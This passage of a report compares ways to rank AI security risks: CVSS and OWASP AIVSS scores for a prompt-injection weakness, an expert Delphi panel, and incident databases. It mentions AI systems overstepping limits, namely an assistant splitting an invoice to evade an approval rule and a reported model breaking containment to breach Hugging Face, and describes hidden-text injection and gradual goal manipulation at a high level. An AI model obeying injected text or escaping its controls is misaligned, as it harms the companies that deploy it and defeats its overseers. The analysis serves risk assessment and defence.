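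In CVSS 4.0, both attacks come over the network, have low complexity, need no privileges, and require only passive user interaction. The chatbot's loss of integrity is low, which gives a score of 5.3 (Medium). Aviv and colleagues rate the loss of integrity as high for both the payment agent and the systems connected to it, which gives 8.3 (High).

CVSS can therefore distinguish the two products if somebody scores each one separately, but this is difficult when the weakness is in a model that thousands of products share. Suppose 2,990 read-only chatbots and ten payment agents use a model that follows instructions in hidden text. A single score for the model would have to be based on the reasonable worst case, so all 3,000 products would get 8.3. Separate scores would be more accurate, but somebody would have to know every product's tools and permissions, which can change whenever a customer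 connects a new tool. Neither approach accounts for how many products share the weakness, since CVSS gives a flaw the same score whether it affects one product or 3,000.

### OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to account for an agent's abilities. The latest version appears to be 0.8, dated 19 March 2026 in Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). Version 1.0 was due this year, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025).

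OWASP starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the distance between that score and 10:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are already using the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. M is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

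The table shows ratings for the chatbot and the payment agent on each factor. The agent's ratings come from Aviv and colleagues, who used version 0.5. That version had a factor for goal-driven planning where version 0.8 has one for language, and the table carries over the planning rating of 1. The chatbot's ratings are illustrative and assume that it uses the same model as the agent.

| Factor | What raises it | Chatbot | Payment agent |
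|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tools | Broad or powerful tools | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language controls its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Its surroundings influence its decisions | 0 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Different results from the same input | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Decisions that are hard to trace | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | Memory | 0.5 | 0.5 |
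| Identity | Changing roles or permissions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Working with other agents | 0 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own prompts, tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| Sum (F) | | 3.0 | 6.5 |

With a working demonstration and no safeguards, the scores are:

- Chatbot: 5.3 + (4.7 × 0.30 × 0.97) = 6.7 (Medium)
- Payment agent: 8.3 + (1.7 × 0.65 × 0.97) = 9.4 (Critical)

The ranking is sensible, but it comes from the CVSS scores rather than the AI factors. The AI factors add 1.4 points to the chatbot's score and only 1.1 to the agent's, although the agent's factors sum to more than twice as much. The agent's CVSS score is already high, which leaves less room for an increase. The AI factors therefore narrow the gap between the two products, from 3.0 points under CVSS to 2.7 under AIVSS.

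OWASP's own examples are also bunched near the top of the scale. It scores ten scenarios, one for each of its main risks to agents. Three are Critical under CVSS. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and the other three are High. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a team that follows its advice would have seven risks tied for first place.

Safeguards can affect the score more than anything else in the formula. Strong safeguards multiply the whole score by 0.67, so a weakness that has them can score at most 6.7, which is Medium. They would lower the payment agent's score from 9.4 to 6.3, below the unprotected chatbot's. OWASP calls the 0.67 a "provisional anchor" and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

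AIVSS helps companies decide what to fix. In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal over many conversations. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the AIVSS score is 7.1. OWASP concludes that the company should limit the assistant's autonomy, memory or tools, because repairing the underlying flaw alone would do little.

OWASP reports no test of whether higher AIVSS scores correspond to more harm. Aviv and colleagues appear to have run the only published test of whether different people reach the same AIVSS ratings. One person had rated threats to the payments protocol. Eight others from universities and industry then practised on two examples and each rated 15 threats from a set of 25. They filled in the CVSS metrics and the AI factors, and the team calculated the scores. In 111 of 120 cases (92.5%), the score fell in the same severity band as the original rating.

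This is promising, but the raters had a detailed rubric and did not have to work out what kind of system each threat affected. The bands are wide, and only 8 of the protocol's 48 threats reached High, so some of the agreement may be due to chance. The test also used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the factors. The payment agent scored 7.2 under that formula and now scores 9.4 with the same ratings.

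### Whether evaluators give the same CVSS score

Evaluators agreed much less in the study by Wunder and colleagues. Its 196 participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. The researchers randomly split them into two groups, and each group scored four weaknesses with version 3.1. The researchers then looked at the metrics that experts had called troublesome.

Participants agreed least about Scope. For each of the five weaknesses where the team examined it, about 60% said that Scope was unchanged and 40% said that it had changed. With that split, two randomly chosen participants would agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The answer for Scope also made the biggest difference to EchoLeak's score.

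Participants disagreed about User Interaction too. For a stored cross-site scripting flaw, the case that resembles EchoLeak, 58% said the attack needed it. One participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to get a Low score, which suggests that some people decide on the severity before filling in the metrics.

Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of the same weaknesses again, and 68% changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different band. Differences in expertise can't fully explain the inconsistency, because the same people gave different ratings. In the main survey, years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on accuracy, and neither did FIRST's training courses, although very few participants had taken one. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had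 never read them.

The study probably exaggerates the problem for an average weakness, because the team deliberately chose metrics that cause disagreement. Also, two of the eight weaknesses were absences of a precaution, which an attacker could not exploit directly. But the other six included some of the most common types of software flaw.

Earlier studies that chose weaknesses largely at random also found disagreement. Wunder and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 people used version 2 of CVSS and 38% of their ratings differed in severity from NVD's. In 2020, Allodi and others compared security professionals with students and found a broad range of scores even among professionals. Allodi's team left out the Scope metric because CVSS's designers disagreed about how to rate it.

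Professional databases also disagree on severity scores. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) cites an ordinary software flaw that NVD scored at 8.8 and another database at 5.5. CVSS 4.0 may reduce such differences by removing the Scope metric, but the studies by Wunder, Holm and Allodi all tested earlier versions.

### Severity is not risk

Defenders of CVSS reply that many critics fault it for measuring risk badly, when it was never meant to measure risk. FIRST says CVSS measures the technical severity of a weakness and nobody should use it to measure risk. Organisations should also consider other factors, such as financial losses and the threat of injury. If a company knows a weakness can do little damage in its systems, it can lower the score with the Environmental metrics. SecurityWeek reports that version 3.1 also lets industries add their own metrics, so AI developers could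 extend CVSS without replacing it.

This is a good answer to the complaint that CVSS ignores how often attacks happen or how many products share a model. It also explains why two scoring systems can disagree without either being wrong, since a weakness can be severe even if no attacker bothers to use it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared the severity bands from CVSS with those from three other systems, including one that predicts exploitation, and found agreement no better than chance, with kappas between −0.01 and 0.01.

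The reply does not help when evaluators disagree about severity itself. It also doesn't match how people use the scores. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 56% of participants used CVSS in risk assessments and 59% used it to set priorities, but only 55% used any of the optional metrics that adapt a score to current threats or their own systems.

A company that wants to rank all its AI security risks needs more than severity scores. A scammer who phones the finance department with a cloned voice may not exploit any weakness in the company's software, so there may be nothing to score. When an AI assistant splits an invoice to avoid an approval rule, there is no attacker, so questions about the attacker's location and privileges don't apply. Even where scores exist, the company can't add them up as it can expected losses, because two weaknesses that score 5 are not equivalent to one that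 scores 10.

Some methods are meant to cover more of the risk. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) used both CVSS 3.1 and an older OWASP method, which also includes the attacker's motive, to score threats to systems built on language models. Six threats were Critical under the OWASP method and none under CVSS. Motive matters to risk, but evaluators can't determine it from the weakness and have to judge for themselves what attackers want.

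## The case for ranking by expert judgment

A company ranking its AI risks has to judge things that no formula covers, such as what attackers want and how often they will attack. Some people would have experts make these judgments directly. Like supporters of scoring, they argue that incident records lag behind new threats. Experts can weigh evidence that never reaches an incident database, such as test results, unpublished work at their own companies and the history of similar technologies. They can also compare harms that have no common unit.

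Experts can rank a type of risk without waiting for incidents to be recorded. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). A register that closed in December 2025 could not have included that case, but a panel of experts surveyed in autumn 2025 had already put AI systems with dangerous abilities, including hacking and spreading by themselves, joint first on its list.

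*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's answers. The team, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. These experts rated risks, whereas the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted rated projects.

### The Delphi method and the panel

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts first answer alone. They then see everyone's answers and reasons, without names, and can revise their own answers, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others, and the written reasons can clear up misunderstandings. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) call the method the gold standard for structured expert judgment, but add that it takes months of coordination.

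Saeri and colleagues ran three survey rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's ratings, anonymous comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments. The form already contained each expert's earlier answers, so they only had to change the ones they had reconsidered. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. The team invited people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and accepted volunteers. Of the 826 people whose invitations it could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Of the 227 who gave a type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in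 government and 9 at frontier AI companies.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Attacks on AI systems had 103 raters, and weapons and cyberattacks had 84.

### Five levels of harm and 100 points

For each risk, the experts estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was between 2025 and 2030. They divided 100 points among the levels, so 20 points on "severe" meant a 20% chance of severe harm. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and the table gives four.

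| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a brief local disruption | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to a city-wide power cut | Up to 1,000 people's identifiable data |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services, or hospitals cannot function | Up to 1 million people's identifiable data |
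| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities lose power, or a whole country loses the internet | More than 1 million people's data, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Several countries lose power | A total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy |

The other six kinds of harm are property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, discrimination, violations of rights and damage to democracy. MIT FutureTech told the experts that if a risk could cause several kinds, they should use the one with the highest level.

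The scale measures harm to society. If a wholesaler's AI assistant leaked 40 customers' records, the harm would count as minor. A leak of all 60,000 customers' records would count as substantial, as would a $50 million loss, even if it bankrupted the company. A security team therefore cannot set its own budget directly from the panel's ranking.

The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short, and experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

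### Where the security risks came

The team ranked the risks by average severity, which is each level's number multiplied by its probability, added up over the five levels. These were the top five under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
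| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

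Attacks carried out with AI therefore came joint first, at least when the panel grouped them with weapons. Fraud and scams had their own category outside the top five. So did attacks on AI systems, whose average severity was at most 3.44 and whose chance of catastrophe with mitigations was between 5% and 10%. Uninstructed actions by AI agents had no separate category. The closest category was AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, whose chance of catastrophe was about 17% under business as usual and 9% with mitigations.

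Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

These averages hide large disagreements among experts. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, describes only the uncertainty in the average. If all 84 raters answered, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points (12.4 / 3.92 × √84). The average and spread would be about the same if four in five experts said 6% and the rest said 80%. The average of 21% may therefore be far from what a typical expert believed. Saeri and colleagues say that most typical severity ratings were close to "substantial", and that the experts disagreed most about the extremes.

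### Two risks with the same average severity

Three risks tied at 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe ranged from 16.6% to 21.5%. An invented example shows how far apart two tied risks can be. Suppose X is data leaks through AI assistants, Y is AI-written malware that attacks power grids, and an expert divides the points like this:

| | Risk X | Risk Y |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible (1) | 0 | 30 |
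| Minor (2) | 10 | 10 |
| Substantial (3) | 80 | 20 |
| Severe (4) | 10 | 10 |
| Catastrophic (5) | 0 | 30 |
| Average severity | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chance of substantial harm or worse | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0% | 30% |

X and Y tie on average severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* uses the chance of substantial harm or worse as a second measure, which puts X first. MIT FutureTech's *AI Priority Risk View* sorts risks by the chance of catastrophe by default, which puts Y first.

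The average produces a tie because it treats the steps between levels as equal. In money, the steps are very unequal, because "minor" starts at $10,000, "severe" at $100 million and "catastrophic" at $100 billion. If every outcome cost only the minimum for its level, the expected loss would be about $11 million for X and $30 billion for Y.

The choice of measure changes the real ranking too. False information ranks fifth by average severity but no higher than seventh by chance of catastrophe, where AI with conflicting goals (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) rank above it. A company worried about AI acting without instructions would miss the closest category, AI with conflicting goals, if it read only the top five by average severity.

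### Real concern or a blunt scale

Surprisingly, the experts gave all 24 risks, including toxic content and the devaluation of creative work, more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophe even with mitigations. They may have been worried about everything, or the scale may have been poor at separating the worst risks from the rest.

There are good reasons to doubt the scale. The top five risks differ by only 0.05 points in average severity. A few unsure experts could also produce the 5% floor. A rater with no idea how bad a risk is might put 20 points on each level. If one rater in four did this and the rest gave catastrophe no points, the average for catastrophe would be 5%.

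The money threshold of $100 billion over five years is also easier to reach than it sounds, because it averages $20 billion a year worldwide. The team originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year. One expert wrote that losses from biased AI seemed "extremely difficult to keep under $20b annually". If such losses add up over the five years, they could count as a catastrophe without any deaths. Axios, by contrast, described the danger as mass harm "that could kill millions".

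But a blunt scale cannot explain everything. The chance of catastrophe differs between some risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information, and the intervals barely overlap. The team also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, so nobody could call everything a top concern. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random.

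Weapons and cyberattacks rank first or second on three measures, which suggests real concern. The 5% floor is much weaker evidence, and the order of risks in the middle of the list may mean little. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth among top concerns but 20th by severity.

The probabilities also cannot be combined into one figure for AI as a whole. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against doing so because the categories overlap. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% (1 − 0.95^24). If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 12%, the highest figure for any single risk with mitigations.

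### Why 84 experts may be worth five

Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers and news stories, so they may share the same mistakes. This greatly reduces the value of a large panel. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 84 experts is only as reliable as that of about five independent ones:

84 / (1 + 83 × 0.2) = 4.8

Delphi can correct a mistake that one expert notices, but not one that everybody makes. Showing experts each other's answers may even make their errors more correlated, because they can anchor on the group's average. They could also anchor on their own earlier answers, which were already filled in on the form. However, the experts gave their first answers before seeing anyone else's, and the team has published its data, so others can look for signs of anchoring.

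The breadth of the categories is a more serious problem for a security team. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from states' autonomous weapons to lone criminals with off-the-shelf AI tools. The 21% could come mostly from fear of engineered viruses, in which case a security team can infer little from it about malware. Saeri and colleagues reply that finer categories would have overloaded the experts, who already had to rate severity in two scenarios, as well as the vulnerability and responsibility of different groups. They suggest that a later study split up only the highest-priority risks.

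Experts on catastrophes also get almost no feedback. A weather forecaster who says there is a 20% chance of rain can check hundreds of such forecasts within a few years, but nobody can do this for attacks that kill a million people. Structured methods seem to help where researchers can check the answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. But these studies mostly used questions whose answers were already known or soon would be, so they are weak evidence about rare disasters.

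The evidence is less encouraging for extreme events. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, although the tournaments used much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri's team says its figures are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but this is a loose standard that 2% and 20% would meet.

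If the panel's probabilities are too high, its ranking could still be reliable, but only if specialists in different fields exaggerated by similar amounts. If every figure is twice what it should be, the order does not change. But different people rated different risks. If the weapons specialists doubled the true figure and the misinformation specialists got theirs right, correcting the error would lower weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 10.5%, below false information.

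### Which forecasts could be scored by 2030

In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery, a co-author of the study, tells Burnham that the team is not saying these harms will definitely happen. Still, the panel gave probabilities with a deadline of September 2030, and people could check some of them.

Expert judgments are easiest to check when they concern visible outcomes. Everybody would notice an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people or cut off power in several countries. For attacks on AI systems, the "severe" level would be a better test, because a breach of more than a million people's data qualifies and investigators could often establish the cause.

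Financial losses are harder to attribute to AI, because somebody would have to estimate how much fraud was due to AI and how much would have happened anyway. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If not, the experts may have been rating dangers that already existed. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Outcomes such as a "global breakdown of truth and trust" have no agreed test.

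The scenarios also make the forecasts hard to score. If governments introduce new safeguards before 2030, the business-as-usual scenario won't have happened, so the forecasts to score would be the ones with mitigations. But nobody specified which mitigations these included.

Even a clear result might do little to show whose forecast was better. Suppose no catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks occurs by the deadline under business as usual. The panel's average gave that outcome a 79% chance, and a sceptic who put the risk at 1% gave it 99%, so the result would favour the sceptic by only 1.25 to 1. Experts also estimated the likelihood of minor, substantial and severe harm. Those forecasts would be more informative, because such harm should happen often enough to show who was wrong.

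## The case for counting incidents

Nobody can check an expert's forecast without a record of what happened. People who favour counting incidents use that record to rank risks by the harm each has already caused. They often point to aviation and medicine, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists among the fields where systematic incident monitoring has improved safety.

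Medicine also shows why tests before release are not enough. If a drug has a serious side effect in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance (e^(−0.3)) of missing it, but doctors who give the drug to a million patients should see about 100 cases. An AI developer that runs 3,000 tests before a release can miss an equally rare failure in the same way.

Even an incomplete record can correct an opinion. If an expert expects at most 50 data leaks a year from AI assistants and a database lists 80 confirmed leaks for a year, the expert is wrong, however many leaks went unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases as a lower limit on harm. Such a record can't show that an estimate is too high, because 80 recorded leaks do not contradict an expert who expects 5,000. But a company with forty risks on its list can at least see which of them have already happened,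 and how.

### How a case gets into a database

Suppose a local newspaper reports on the wholesaler's March leak, which began with hidden text in an email. Anyone can submit the article to the AI Incident Database. According to McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, people review each submission, then people and software classify it. Several articles about one event count as several reports but one incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents for March 2026. The database also records similar events involving the same systems as "variants". If the same email worked against a hundred companies with the same assistant, the attacks might appear as one incident with variants.

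AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, has a similar process. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that anyone can report to either collection and that both review submissions before publishing them. Both draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). AIAAIC's scope is wider and includes job losses and misleading marketing. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. Its definition of an incident, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), requires an event "that becomes public", so a leak that the wholesaler kept secret would not count.

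The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also groups news reports into events, and includes hazards that have not yet caused harm. Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates there than in the AI Incident Database, as well as articles that describe a trend instead of a single event. They searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and got 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and trend articles, only three individual cases remained.

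The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) takes its entries, which include weaknesses as well as incidents, from research papers and news. MITRE's ATLAS also includes case studies of attacks, and outsiders can propose new ones. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies produced more than 20 case studies.

### The 32 anonymous reports

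Bieringer and colleagues list the size and sources of nine collections as of July 2026. AIAAIC is not among them.

| Collection | Entries | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | over 16,600 | News and research papers |
| Huntr | over 2,300 | Registered users |
| AI Risk Database | over 2,000 | Registered users |
| AVID | over 1,500 | News and research papers |
| AI Incident Database | over 1,500 | News and research papers |
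| Deepfake database | 200 | News |
| LVE (flaws in language models) | 136 | News, research papers and registered users |
| Cases collected by Grosse and others | 32 | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | News and research papers |

Five of the nine collections rely entirely on news and research papers. Three accept reports from registered users, but their entries are reproducible problems, a format that suits a flaw in a model better than a leak at a company. That leaves the 32 anonymous cases, out of more than 24,000 entries. Not all of those are attacks on AI, because the collection also covers ethical problems and ordinary security. Bieringer and colleagues expect more first-hand reports once laws such as the EU's AI Act require them.

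News coverage also affects which events appear. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed five recent additions. Two were about police officers who used a licence-plate reader to track women. The others were about an AI scribe that added false drug use to a patient's medical record, sexual deepfakes of a man's former neighbour, and a knife attack that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. None was about an attack on an AI system. A local television station had reported one of the police cases almost four years earlier, in October 2022.

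### Severity labels in the MIT AI Incident Tracker

A list of incidents is of little use for judging severity until somebody rates each one. The MIT AI Incident Tracker does this for the AI Incident Database, with software that the company Arcola AI built and runs. According to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports on each incident and rates 13 kinds of harm on five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten of the 13 kinds come from an earlier taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation.

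"Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. If no journalist asked what the wholesaler's leak had cost, its financial harm would be labelled "negligible", just as it would be if the leak had cost nothing.

The ratings are also hard to add up. An incident that causes several kinds of harm can appear in several totals. Because the tracker rates incidents one at a time, it misses harm that accumulates across incidents. A thousand leaks of 40 records each would expose 40,000 records, but the tracker would show a thousand small incidents.

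The makers warn that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that the reports vary in quality and detail. They say agreement between the language model and expert consensus is about as high as agreement between two experts, but they have not yet published the study. Agreement between experts may not be a high standard, since the three coders in the test by Bieringer and colleagues disagreed most about harm.

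According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. The tracker's makers advise users to treat such trends as indicative and check them against other evidence.

### How the share of security incidents changes

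Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection in *RiskNet*. They filtered about 683 million news items and other records, mostly in English and Chinese, and kept 264,776 reports of specific events. Software then grouped the reports into 54,386 incidents, and a language model labelled each incident using categories from MIT's taxonomy. The AI Incident Database has published labels from the same taxonomy for 988 of its incidents, so the labels in the two collections can be compared.

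| Category | RiskNet | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and their vulnerabilities | 9.1% | at most 7.7% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 18.2% | about 0.6% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 11.8% | 19.5% |

The 7.7% is an upper limit because it also includes privacy violations. The 0.6% comes from subtraction. The database has 283 incidents of misuse, of which 193 are fraud and 84 are disinformation or surveillance, which leaves six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

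A company using RiskNet would rank cyberattacks and weapons above fraud, but in the AI Incident Database it would find 32 cases of fraud for each case of cyberattacks or weapons. Part of the difference may come from the sources. About two-thirds of RiskNet's event reports come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, while the AI Incident Database is weighted towards events that the English-language press covered. Because cyberattacks and weapons share a category, stories about military drones could also have raised RiskNet's figure without any increase in hacking.

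The labels may also explain some of the difference. When RiskNet's model assigned the 25 detailed categories, about 93% of its yes-or-no decisions were correct. But if each incident belongs in two categories, a model that never assigned any would be right 92% of the time. The F1 score is a better measure because it is high only if the model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. The model's F1 score was 0.58 out of 1, and only 0.37 when rare categories counted as much as common ones.

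RiskNet's incident total is also uncertain. An early rule for grouping reports merged more than 260,000 of them into one incident. Zhang and colleagues then required every report in a group to match every other report. In a test with 351 known incidents, this stricter method produced 476 groups, or 36% too many. If the error rate were the same across the full collection, the true total would be about 40,000 incidents rather than 54,386. Events with more reports may be more likely to be split, which would inflate the share of the kinds of incidents the press covers most.

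The choice of categories can change the result even when the incidents come from the same database. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) sorted 133 incidents that appeared in the AI Incident Database between May and November 2025. Misuse made up 61%, unreliable outputs 27% and attacks through suppliers 5%. Under MIT's labels, misuse made up only 29% of the 988 incidents. The two counts cover different periods, but they also define misuse differently. Huwyler's category includes both attacks on AI, such as prompt injection, and attacks carried out with AI, such as deepfakes, so a security team cannot tell how much of the 61% concerns its own systems. The paper also contradicts itself, since another passage says that the 133 incidents date from 2019 to 2025 and that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures.

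The share of security incidents can also be very high, depending on where the cases come from. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), 95% of the labelled cases are security incidents, because most of them come from vulnerability databases.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

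recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

The middle quantity is the base rate, but the databases give only the product. Suppose the wholesaler records six leaks in 480,000 sessions one year and 12 leaks in 1,440,000 sessions the next. Recorded leaks have doubled but use has tripled, so the rate has fallen by a third, from 1.25 to 0.83 leaks per 100,000 sessions. Someone who saw only the number of leaks might conclude that the assistant had become twice as dangerous.

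The improvement could also be an illusion. Suppose the company noticed 60% of its leaks in the first year but only 40% in the second, because its staff had stopped checking the assistant's outgoing mail. Then the actual number of leaks rose from 10 to 30. Use also tripled, so the rate did not change.

Mengesha and colleagues worked through a real case, American users who talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The team estimated that all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, while those in which a chatbot responded harmfully rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a harmful response therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though recorded incidents increased. These estimates are rough. When the team allowed for uncertainty, it found a 59% chance that use had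 grown while the rate fell, a 10% chance that the rate had risen, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive.

Attacks are harder to measure this way because attackers do not publish how often they try, and few people report failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify voice-clone fraud only with a weak measure of exposure, which did not count the people scammers had targeted.

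The best data on exposure come from self-driving cars. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used California's records of autonomous miles driven and the collision reports that the state requires from companies testing such cars. They had no comparable data for deepfakes, so they counted the stars, a kind of bookmark, that GitHub users had given to eight popular deepfake projects, and halved the value of each star every two years. Stars may show how many programmers are interested in deepfakes, but a fraudster who pays for a commercial voice-cloning service does not add any.

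Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone cannot determine the risk. They suggest that experts study the data and decide which of six phases a kind of incident has reached, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". This brings back expert judgment, but the experts would have to explain their decision in light of the record.

The share of incidents that databases record is as uncertain as exposure. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet. That could be because its products are dangerous, because many people use them, or because journalists often write about them.

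The press and the databases can also amplify each other. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post by the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran an article whose headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Articles like this can lead journalists to look for more cases, which then enter the database.

Many incidents never reach a journalist. The wholesaler's staff may not notice that the assistant has sent an extra email, and an employee who pays a fake invoice may never learn that a chatbot wrote it. Companies that notice have reasons to keep quiet. McGregor, who runs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, points out that accident data can improve a product but can also create legal liability for its maker. McGregor thinks sharing security data is commercially simpler, because companies already work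 together to make their products more secure.

### Asking practitioners and providers

A survey can include companies that would never talk to a newspaper and companies with nothing to report. Grosse and others have surveyed people who work with AI. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) confirmed an earlier finding that companies feared data poisoning more than other attacks on AI. It also found that practitioners confused security with safety, which makes their answers harder to interpret. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) then compared the attacks that academics study with the ways companies use AI. Earlier studies had found low to medium concern about such attacks, and the 2023 results suggest this was reasonable because companies gave outsiders little access to their models. Assistants that read strangers' emails have since given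 attackers more access.

How much companies fear an attack doesn't show how often it happens. To estimate a rate, researchers have to ask each company how many attacks it had in a fixed period. Suppose six of 200 companies say that an attacker made their assistant leak data last year. That is 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 6%, so even a fairly large survey gives only a rough figure. If half the affected companies did not notice, the real figure is nearer 6%. The interval does not allow for this, or for the possibility that companies with an embarrassing leak refused to answer.

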